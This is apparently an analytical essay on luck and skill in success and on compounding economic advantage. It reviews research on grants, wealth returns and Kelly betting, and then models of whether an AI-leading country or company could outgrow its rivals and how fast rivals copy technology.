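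Research grants provide a test with much larger prizes. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs by review score and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally promising, so the €250,000 grants are assigned almost at random among them.

Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. Excluding the first grant, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the near misses over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% compared with 19%). But winning did not measurably increase their publications or citations.

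Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the near misses applied for a mid-career grant, compared with about 59% of the narrow winners. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners, with their success rate per application unchanged, about 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%. In the urn, the more skilled side overtakes a lucky rival only because it keeps playing, so a scientist who stops applying can't catch up this way.

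The Dutch gap may be unusually large or lasting. In the United States, *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that near misses each received $0.29 million less than narrow winners from the National Institutes of Health over the first five years, but the gap disappeared in the next five. Near misses also outperformed narrow winners in their research, although this may be because less promising near misses were more likely to give up. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found that winners later raised more research money. Their academic output was no different overall, though women who won gained citations and influence.

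### How much does "Talent vs Luck" prove?

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, make a much stronger claim for chance. They conclude from a computer simulation that the most talented people almost never become the most successful, and moderately talented but luckier people overtake them.

The simulation places 1,000 people at fixed points on a map. Their talent averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each starts with 10 units of capital. For 40 years, 250 lucky events and 250 unlucky ones drift across the map at random. When a lucky event reaches someone, that person's capital doubles with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky event always halves it.

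In the run that Pluchino and colleagues describe in detail, the richest person ended with 2,560 units of capital and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. The 20 richest people held 44% of the total.

Much of this follows from how few events people meet. The average person meets only about 1.35 lucky events in a career. Consider two people with talents of 0.7 and 0.6 who each meet the same number of lucky events and no unlucky ones. With one event each, the more talented person finishes ahead 28% of the time and behind 18% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With 100 events each, the more talented person finishes ahead 92% of the time and behind 6%.

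Talent also matters more at the top than the richest person's case suggests. Turning 10 units into 2,560 takes eight more doublings than halvings. Someone with a talent of 0.61 has about a 2% chance of seizing eight lucky events in a row, while someone with a talent of 0.89 has a 39% chance. The richest person is still unlikely to be the most talented, because very few people meet that many lucky events and only one person in 1,000 is the most talented. If everyone met exactly eight, those who seized them all would have an average talent of 0.71, more than one standard deviation above the mean.

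The simulation leaves out other ways ability helps, such as moving to where the opportunities are, avoiding accidents, and learning from experience. Pluchino and colleagues consider the rules generous to talent because talented people make better use of good luck. But this advantage helps little if someone meets only one or two opportunities.

Salganik and colleagues found that better songs did better on average in Music Lab, yet the experiment has been cited as evidence that a song's success had nothing to do with its quality.

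The simulation is more convincing about inequality. In *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck model* (2019), Challet, Pluchino and colleagues studied a simpler version with only lucky events. They showed that wealth becomes very unequal even if everybody has the same talent, because each success multiplies what a person already has. They add that when a hard selection process leaves only a few candidates with nearly equal talent, luck must decide most of what happens next. The same would apply to any small group of closely matched rivals, such as the leading firms in an industry.

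### What a winning record reveals

Suppose an observer knows that one of two sides has a 10% edge in skill but not which one, and can see only who leads after 1,000 rounds. Without feedback, the leader is the more skilled side about 93% of the time. In the urn, where each side starts with one unit, the figure is about 65%. Even if one side wins every round in the urn, the chance that it is the more skilled one rises only to about 78%.

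The result is stronger evidence about skill when the difference in skill could be large. If one side were twice as skilled as the other, it would lead after 1,000 rounds in more than 99% of contests. Dominance is therefore good evidence that the winner was not much less skilled than its rivals, but weak evidence that it was slightly more skilled. Similarly, Music Lab's charts separated the best songs from the worst much more reliably than they ranked the songs in between.

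Running a single contest for longer helps the more skilled side only a little, because early luck still affects the later rounds. After 25,000 rounds of the urn, the more skilled side leads about 72% of the time. If the same number of rounds is split into 25 separate contests of 1,000, each starting again from one unit, the more skilled side wins the majority of them about 94% of the time. To prevent this, the weaker side would need early luck in most of the contests, not just one.

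A record of repeated wins can distinguish skill from luck only if the winner does not carry its advantage into the next contest. Chess players start every game with the same pieces, so a long series of games shows which player is better, even when the two are closely matched. A founder's second successful company is weaker evidence of skill, because the first success attracted investors and staff. Europe's rise to global power happened only once, so the outcome alone cannot show how much of it was due to skill.

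## How fast does reinvestment widen a small difference in judgement?

Part of the advantage a successful founder brings to the next venture is money, and reinvesting that money can widen the gap even if the founder's judgement never improves. If two fortunes start equal and grow at steady rates, one a percentage point a year faster than the other, the faster-growing one is e^(0.01t) times as large as the other after t years.

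| Growth advantage per year | Years until twice as rich | Years until 10 times as rich | Years until 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 69 | 230 | 460 |
| 3 points | 23 | 77 | 154 |
| 10 points | 7 | 23 | 46 |

Over a 40-year career, an advantage of one percentage point in annual return leaves the better investor about 49% richer, while a ten-point advantage leaves them about 55 times as rich. A head start matters much less, since starting out 5% richer is worth only about five years of a one-point advantage. If growth sped up with size, these gaps would open sooner.

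### Kelly betting

How fast an investor's money grows depends on how much they stake as well as how well they predict. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet pays back twice the stake. Someone who bets everything on heads gains 20% per bet on average, but loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. If 1,000 people do this, each with their own coin, about six still have money after ten bets. Those six have 1,024 times what they started with, and an observer might mistake their luck for exceptional judgement. After 20 bets, there is a 96% chance that all 1,000 have lost everything.

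In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this coin, that stake is 20% of the bettor's money, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% per bet. Staking 40% doubles the average gain, from 4% to 8% per bet, yet the typical bettor slowly loses money, because recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain.

J. Bradford DeLong and three co-authors argued in 1991 that overconfident traders, who take too much risk, could survive as a group if the lucky few grew rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley (2008) reply in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that this requires infinitely many traders. In any group of fixed size, the traders' luck eventually runs out, as it does for the 1,000 bettors.

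### Two traders who disagree by five points

Staking 20% of one's money on heads has the same effect as putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails, because the 40% on tails cancels 40% of the bet on heads. Kelly's rule therefore amounts to dividing the money according to how likely one thinks each outcome is. A second trader, who thinks the chance of heads is 55%, puts 55% on heads and 45% on tails.

Each heads raises the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 9%, and each tails lowers it by 11%. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises per bet by

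0.6 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005

At that rate, the first trader becomes 100 times as rich as the second after about 900 bets, but luck matters a great deal. The first trader has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 94% chance after 900, when they will probably be between 5 and 2,000 times as rich as the second.

The growth advantage is roughly proportional to the square of the second trader's error, so small errors cost very little.

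| Second trader's belief | Average rise in the log ratio per bet | Bets until a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 230 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 900 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | 22,000 |

Halving a trader's error removes about three quarters of the resulting disadvantage, so further gains in accuracy bring sharply diminishing returns. When two traders are both nearly right, compounding barely widens the gap in their wealth.

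### When the best forecaster ends up with everything

In the 1950s, economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that markets work like natural selection, because firms that make bad decisions lose money and shrink. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace this idea from firms to investors and quote Alchian's warning that the winner only has to be better than its actual competitors, which may all be mediocre.

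The coin example shows how selection among investors works. Suppose the two traders bet against each other by buying two kinds of contract, one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails. The price of each contract is the average of the probabilities the traders assign to that outcome, weighted by their wealth. If they start equally rich, the heads contract costs 57.5 cents. Both traders pay the same prices, so the ratio of their wealth changes as before. Once the first trader is 100 times as rich as the second, the first holds 99% of the money and the heads contract costs almost 60 cents, so the first trader has little left to win.

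Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change just as a statistician would revise the probabilities of two competing theories. The market price therefore becomes more accurate even if neither trader learns anything. But it can't become more accurate than the best trader's belief. If nobody's belief is closer to the truth than 58%, the price settles at 58 cents.

Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who follow a rule like Kelly's eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that the best forecasters may not win if nobody follows that rule, since someone can predict well and still bet badly. Sandroni found that accurate forecasters do win when traders also choose how much to save, provided they are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006) extended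 this result to a much wider range of economies in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*

The theorem has three main conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible event. Traders must be equally patient, and the economy's total resources must stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, traders with correct beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth, however cautious or bold they are. For example, if a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, 60% of an endless series of tosses will be heads. A trader who believes the chance is 55% is certain that the share will be 55%, and so gladly sells any claim to wealth in a future where it is 60%.

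### How a worse forecaster can win

A more patient trader, who spends less of their wealth, can overtake a more accurate one. In the coin example, suppose the more accurate trader spends 5% of their wealth after each bet. If the less accurate trader spends 4.5%, their lower spending slightly more than cancels the five-point difference in judgement. If they spend only 4%, they become 100 times as rich as the more accurate trader after about 860 bets. More generally, Blume and Easley give each trader a "survival index", which is the logarithm of their patience minus a measure of the error in their beliefs. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses almost everything.

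Incomplete markets can also favour the worse forecaster. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two people buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other always expects it to triple and therefore saves more. In nine periods, the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5%. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but the accurate buyer's inability to bet against the optimist's forecast is realistic. Most people can't bet against a neighbour's business plan either.

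Attitudes to risk matter again if the economy keeps growing. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who disagree about the economy's growth rate. If they have identical preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". But if their preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

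The 55% trader also never learns, which is implausible after 900 tosses. Suppose instead that a trader starts with no idea of the coin's bias but updates their estimate after each toss. By a formula in Blume and Easley's survey, someone who knew the bias from the start would typically be 15 to 20 times as rich as the learner after 900 bets. After that, the ratio of their wealth grows only with the square root of the number of bets, so increasing it another tenfold takes 90,000 bets in total. The better forecaster's lead keeps compounding quickly only if new questions keep arising that the other hasn't yet worked out.

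### Do some people keep earning higher returns?

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office has unusually complete records of what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses these records to calculate the yearly returns that Norwegians aged 20 to 75 earned on their wealth from 2005 to 2015. The average return, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year after inflation.

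People's circumstances, including their education, wealth and mix of assets and debts, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Allowing for lasting differences between individuals raised this to a half. After tax, someone at the 90th percentile of these lasting differences earned about 6.5 percentage points a year more than someone at the 10th. Over 40 years, that gap would make one of two equal sums more than ten times as large as the other. But luck doesn't average out completely over 11 years, and correcting for this reduces the estimated spread by about a sixth.

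These differences could come from skill, but also from a lasting taste for risk or help from a rich family. Fagereng and colleagues cite a study by Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini, which concluded that richer people's higher expected returns are mostly compensation for risk.

Fagereng and colleagues tried to separate skill from risk by looking at bank deposits small enough for the government to insure in full. Even then, some people consistently earned more than others with similar balances. Allowing for lasting differences between individuals raised the explained share of the variation in returns from 52% to 60%. People with more education tended to choose banks that paid better interest. This is good evidence that some of the difference comes from knowledge or effort, though finding a better savings account is much easier than outguessing other traders.

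Education has a modest measurable effect on investment returns. Among people with similar wealth and assets, economics graduates earned annual returns about 0.73 percentage points higher than people who had only finished high school. Fagereng and colleagues estimate that a graduate who saved the same amount every year for 40 years would therefore have about 25% more at retirement.

Lasting differences in returns were much smaller for financial assets, such as deposits, bonds and shares, than for private businesses. An ordinary saver can buy the same fund as an expert but usually can't buy part of the expert's restaurant. Even among business owners, lasting differences between owners explained less than 8% of the variation in returns. Most of the rest was probably luck or changing conditions.

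A family's advantage also fades quickly. A father whose lasting return was 5 points above average typically had children whose returns were only about 0.6 points above average. A one-point advantage is therefore very unlikely to last the 460 years needed to produce a hundredfold gap.

### Does thinking faster make wealth compound faster?

In the coin example, the trader's advantage grows with each bet, so how quickly it builds depends on how often the trader can bet. A hundredfold gap takes less than four years with one bet per trading day and 75 years with one a month. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would still have to wait just as long for the result of each coin toss.

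Fast thinking can increase the number of bets if good opportunities are going unnoticed. Many copies of an AI system could study thousands of markets at once and find bets that a human investor would never have time to consider. Each bet still needs money and someone willing to take the other side.

The speed of trading also affects whether rivals learn before they lose their money. Blume and Easley give the example of the housing market in Ithaca, New York, where sales are so rare that people may learn from one another faster than they trade. In large financial markets, trading can be much faster than learning, so wealth can move to the better forecasters before the others catch up. A fast reasoner seems to have the best chance of compounding an edge there. Yet lasting differences in returns on financial assets were small among Norwegians, although most of those investors were ordinary savers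 who kept the bulk of their financial wealth in the bank.

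## Could one country or company outgrow all its rivals with AI?

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate stay the same size relative to each other. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large a century from now. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that advanced AI could change this by making growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one and increase its relative lead, even if both were equally well run.

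### Growth that speeds up with size

Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and extra machines soon add little without people to run them. Davidson's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the work people do, including physical work using robots. With AGI, a country could turn output into more labour, use that labour to produce more output, and repeat. That loop alone would make growth fast but steady. If a larger economy also invents more, each machine and robot becomes more productive, and growth accelerates.

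Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment, the economy is growing at a yearly rate of k × Y. Suppose two economies that don't trade or copy each other start at 100 and 90, and k is 0.0005 for both.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's yearly growth rate at that moment |
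|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 1.11 | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 164 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 15 | 400 | 277 | 1.44 | 20% |
| 19 | 2,000 | 621 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 19.9 | 20,000 | 861 | 23 | 1,000% |

The gap hardly seems to change for 15 years, and then it widens very quickly. In year 20 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it down.

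The smaller economy follows the same path about 2.2 years later. For example, it produces 2,000 in year 21.2, while the larger economy does so in year 19. The delay stays constant, but the leader's relative advantage increases as growth speeds up. In this model, the leader's output divided by the follower's equals 1 plus the leader's growth rate multiplied by the delay in years. With a delay of 2.2 years, the leader is 11% larger when it grows at 5% and 23 times as large when it grows at 1,000%.

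The constant k covers everything that affects growth apart from size, including how well people or AI systems think. If two economies both start at 100 and one has a k that is 5% higher, it is 5% larger after 10 years, 82% larger after 18 and 20 times as large after 19. A smaller economy can also overtake a larger one if its k is high enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies by saving more or ignoring environmental rules. In the formula, an economy that starts at 90 eventually outgrows one that starts at 100 if its k is more than about 11% higher.

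Fast growth alone does not widen the relative gap between economies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several growth forecasts, including a steady 18% a year from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30% a year or more from the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. If two economies both grew by a steady 18% a year, the ratio of their sizes would stay the same. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that a related analysis by the researcher Damon Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is.

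A country could also outgrow a rival if both grew at steady rates but its own rate stayed higher. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares economies that use AI as a tool with economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. It projects that by 2045 the second kind will grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster. If two rivals started at equal size and that difference lasted, the faster one would be 100 times as large as the other after about 18 years. But the slower country would have a very strong reason to adopt AI agents too, long before then.

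### Trade, copying and the danger of a precedent

The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc three times its size. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

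Davidson thinks this is plausible. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would reach 73%.

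Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A leader that could survive this might not have to stop trading, because the threat could win it better terms of trade. Davidson considers a gradual separation especially plausible.

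The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. But copying can be very slow. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

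AI developers reveal a lot about their technology just by doing business. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with computing power. A rival that buys access to a model can train its own model on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

AI could even spread production further. Suppose American companies have the best AI, which can design better robots but still needs factories and people to build them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the companies would earn more by selling their AI's services abroad. American AI might direct workers building robots in a German factory, and those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might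 keep most of the profit.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, reducing the country's income to raise its future share of world income. Davidson doubts it would do so in normal circumstances. It might if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step toward the second scenario. China and its allies could do the same if China led.

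A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world could set a precedent that endangers its own members. If 51 people out of 100 with equal resources can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

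Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It is unclear whether any country would make that effort.

Even then, the followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and its growth slowed. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would make its lead permanent. It could increase its share beyond 90% only if arriving first let it take more than 90% of that energy.

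Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from imposing its will on Russia. An economic lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, only if it produced a way around nuclear deterrence.

### Does a lead survive when everyone speeds up?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, began a debate about whether gradual progress could still give one AI project a decisive advantage. Many people thought it could not, and expected something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many competing projects and no single winner. They often cited Paul Christiano in support.

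Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion. The Germany of 1939 could probably have conquered the world of 1910, so a 30-year lead would have been enough in that era. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. A project could keep such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own. Spying and leaks would speed up much less than research, because they depend largely on people.

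Christiano replied that a company that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than competitors that sell theirs, so it can afford less research. He accepted, however, that a major power could pull ahead and then easily win a war. Another critic pointed out that the 30-year figure came from large countries, while an AI project starts far smaller. A third doubted the example because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel for Germany's tanks.

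Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which was treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas. If its field produces 100 ideas a year, the project is one year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. Similarly, two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

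Davidson's formula keeps the follower 2.2 years behind the leader, so the ratio between their economies rises as the leader's growth speeds up. Shared discoveries can shorten that delay. If copying kept the follower only three months behind, a leader growing at 100% a year would be 25% larger than the follower instead of 3.2 times as large. To keep the ratio the same, the delay must halve each time the leader's growth rate doubles.

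The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up copying as much as discovery. Kokotajlo argued, in reply to Davidson, that people without equally good AI would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made, by which time it would be obsolete. Davidson expects followers to have powerful AI of their own or to buy access to the leader's, and sees no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation. Much of this disagreement is about how far behind the followers' AI would be.

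*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models copying as a process that closes a fixed fraction of the gap in AI capability each month. Suppose that fraction is 5% and the leader's research adds one unit a month more than the follower's. The gap settles at 20 units, because 5% of 20 is the one unit that research adds. If the leader's monthly advantage rises to 10 units, the gap grows toward 200 units. Copying at a fixed rate therefore keeps the gap bounded only if the leader's advantage in research speed is also bounded.

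### Could a single company do it?

A company might find it easier than a country to coordinate its staff and refuse deals that help its rivals, but it starts much smaller. Davidson describes how a company might still succeed. It would have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also have to win over the government or keep it from intervening.

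The company would then need more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose instead that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time. If it doubles once a year, the company has only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

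Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would make the plan hopeless. In a later note, Davidson argues that the estimate should start after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software, when they would be better at designing robots. This makes success more plausible, but Davidson still considers it unlikely. A government would have strong national security reasons to stop the company, and its suppliers could demand a large share of the profits.

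### Three gaps that feed one another

A leader could also pull away without its growth speeding up as it gets larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy that both have AGI. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware, such as chips and data centres, they have to run it on. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

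This is a more detailed version of the gap equation from the beginning. The gaps are in logarithms, so a 5% lead is a gap of about 0.05 and a hundredfold lead is a gap of 4.6. When there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change as follows:

change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β measures how much a developer learns from wider use of its AI, and ρ measures how much its use grows as its technology improves. Without these effects, the technology gap between rivals would close at rate a and the deployment gap at rate b. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/b, which can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(ab). If βρ is greater than ab, that technology gap is more than 1, so the lead widens.

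In one of Sytsma's examples, the feedbacks β and ρ are both 0.9 and the decay rates a and b are both 0.2. The lead widens quickly because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is much larger than the product of the decay rates, 0.04. The logarithm of the income ratio grows by about 70% a year, so a 5% lead in income becomes a hundredfold lead in about six and a half years.

But the leader would soon run short of hardware, and deployment could then grow only as fast as the leader could build chips and data centres. In the same example, each unit of income gap adds 0.1 a year to the hardware gap, which otherwise shrinks by 20% a year. The income gap then grows by about 15% a year instead of 70%, so a 5% lead takes about 30 years to become a hundredfold one.

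The shortage slows the leader but can also keep the follower behind, because the richer economy can afford more of the scarce hardware. More hardware allows wider use of AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. The lead widens if βμ is greater than a × (c − μ), where μ is the share of the income gap that feeds into hardware and c is the rate at which the hardware gap otherwise closes. In the example, βμ is 0.09 and a × (c − μ) is 0.02, so the lead widens.

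This second route matters because rivals may copy a model but be unable to use it as extensively. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek can close the gap in capabilities but not the gaps in deployment and hardware.

The third route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the equations, a becomes negative, so the technology gap widens even without the effect of deployment.

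### How much of the result comes from the assumptions?

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. In about 20% of the simulations, the gap tended to close. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, 39% to 62% of them reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the rest, the gap tended to widen, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

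Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing technology. The hardware route accounted for 80 of the others, and the deployment route alone for only two, mainly because hardware usually ran short.

These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to simulate, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap widens itself from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50. Any value above zero makes the gap self-reinforcing, so it was self-reinforcing by assumption in 62.5% of the draws. All of those simulations must diverge, because nothing else in the model can offset a gap that widens itself.

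About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws would have had self-reinforcing technology, and roughly 78% of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The next table shows how the overall result would change if self-reinforcement were more or less common and the other ranges stayed the same.

| Share of simulations with self-reinforcing technology | Share reaching a hundredfold gap in 20 years |
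|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5%, as in Sytsma's simulations | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Anyone who thinks self-reinforcement unlikely should therefore expect a hundredfold gap much less often than Sytsma's simulations suggest.

Even the 5% depends on generous assumptions about feedback. Sytsma drew the feedback parameters β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, acknowledging that there was no evidence to narrow the range. Their average values multiply to 0.25, while the average decay rates for technology and deployment, without self-reinforcement, multiply to about 0.03. A typical draw therefore far exceeds the threshold for a widening lead, at least until hardware runs short.

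The upper limit of 0.50 for self-reinforcement is also questionable. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The resulting difference in speed would add about 0.5 to the technology gap each year, whatever the gap's size, but the model makes the gap grow by 50% of its current size each year. The two increases are equal when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model widens the gap faster than the estimate implies.

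Nothing in the model limits this growth. At a rate of 0.50, a 5% technology lead becomes a hundredfold lead in about nine years, even without the other feedbacks. After 20 years, the ratio has more than 460 digits. Sytsma treats the equations as an approximation and notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would in some cases level off at a very large but finite size.

The simulations also provide little evidence about very small edges. The temporary head start adds as much as 1 a year to each gap, so after two years the leader could be about seven times ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. As in the simpler gap equation, a smaller initial gap would only delay the result. Halving it adds about four and a half years in the example with scarce hardware.

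### What can a follower do once it is far behind?

Sytsma also tested two responses by a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich. The first, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its deployment. The second, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years, counting only simulations that would otherwise have reached one.

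| Response at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap under self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Sytsma concludes that such an explosion is very hard to stop once the gap is large. This partly reflects Sytsma's assumption that strong denial lowers the self-reinforcement rate by 0.06. The simulated rates run up to 0.50, so most stay well above zero. A response that cut the rate by 0.3 would stop many more explosions, though no one knows whether any real policy could do that.

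The results without self-reinforcement are more encouraging for followers, but they come from only about 80 simulations. A hundredfold gap took a median of about 14.5 years to open, compared with about 10 years in the simulations with self-reinforcement, where the fastest took three years.

Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower used it early enough. Without self-reinforcement, even at a fivefold gap, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial, and using it sooner made little difference.

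A real follower might struggle to carry out strong denial. By the time the leader is five times as rich, it may control much of the supply chain that the follower wants to cut off. The model has only two economies and leaves out alliances and trade in goods, so the follower can't lose access to the leader's products or get help from anyone else.

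## How quickly do rivals copy a technological or military lead?

Davidson's and Sytsma's models assume a speed at which followers copy, and a leader's prospects depend heavily on it. In some historical cases where copying time has been measured, it ranges from about a year to nearly half a century. The range is so wide mainly because catching up takes three steps. A rival has to learn of an advance, make a working version of its own, and put that version to wide use.

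### From rumour to working copy

Secrets don't last long in ordinary industry. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how soon technical information reached their rivals. News of a decision to develop a new product or process usually got out within 12 to 18 months, and details of how a new product or process worked leaked within about a year. If development takes three years, competitors tend to know about a project by the time it is half finished. The information spreads through suppliers, customers, patent applications and engineers who change jobs.

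Firms typically take several years to build on one another's work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures this delay by how soon firms cite each other. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

A firm that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research managers and found that in 86% of industries, copying a major unpatented product cost more than half as much as the original research. The economist F. M. Scherer cites this result and adds that a company imitating a new airliner may need as much money and time as the first developer. Mansfield and two co-authors found in 1981 that imitation took, on average, about 70% as long as the original innovation. Leaders were thus protected mostly by the work that followers had to repeat, and only a little by secrecy.

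### From the first copy to wide use

Countries copy technology much more slowly than firms do. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. Records often begin long after a technology arrived, so they inferred its arrival date from the shape of its later usage curve. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

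The 45-year average is a bad guide to how long a leader can stay ahead of its closest rival. It includes many poor countries, and it counts from the date of invention, when even the inventor's own country hardly used the technology.

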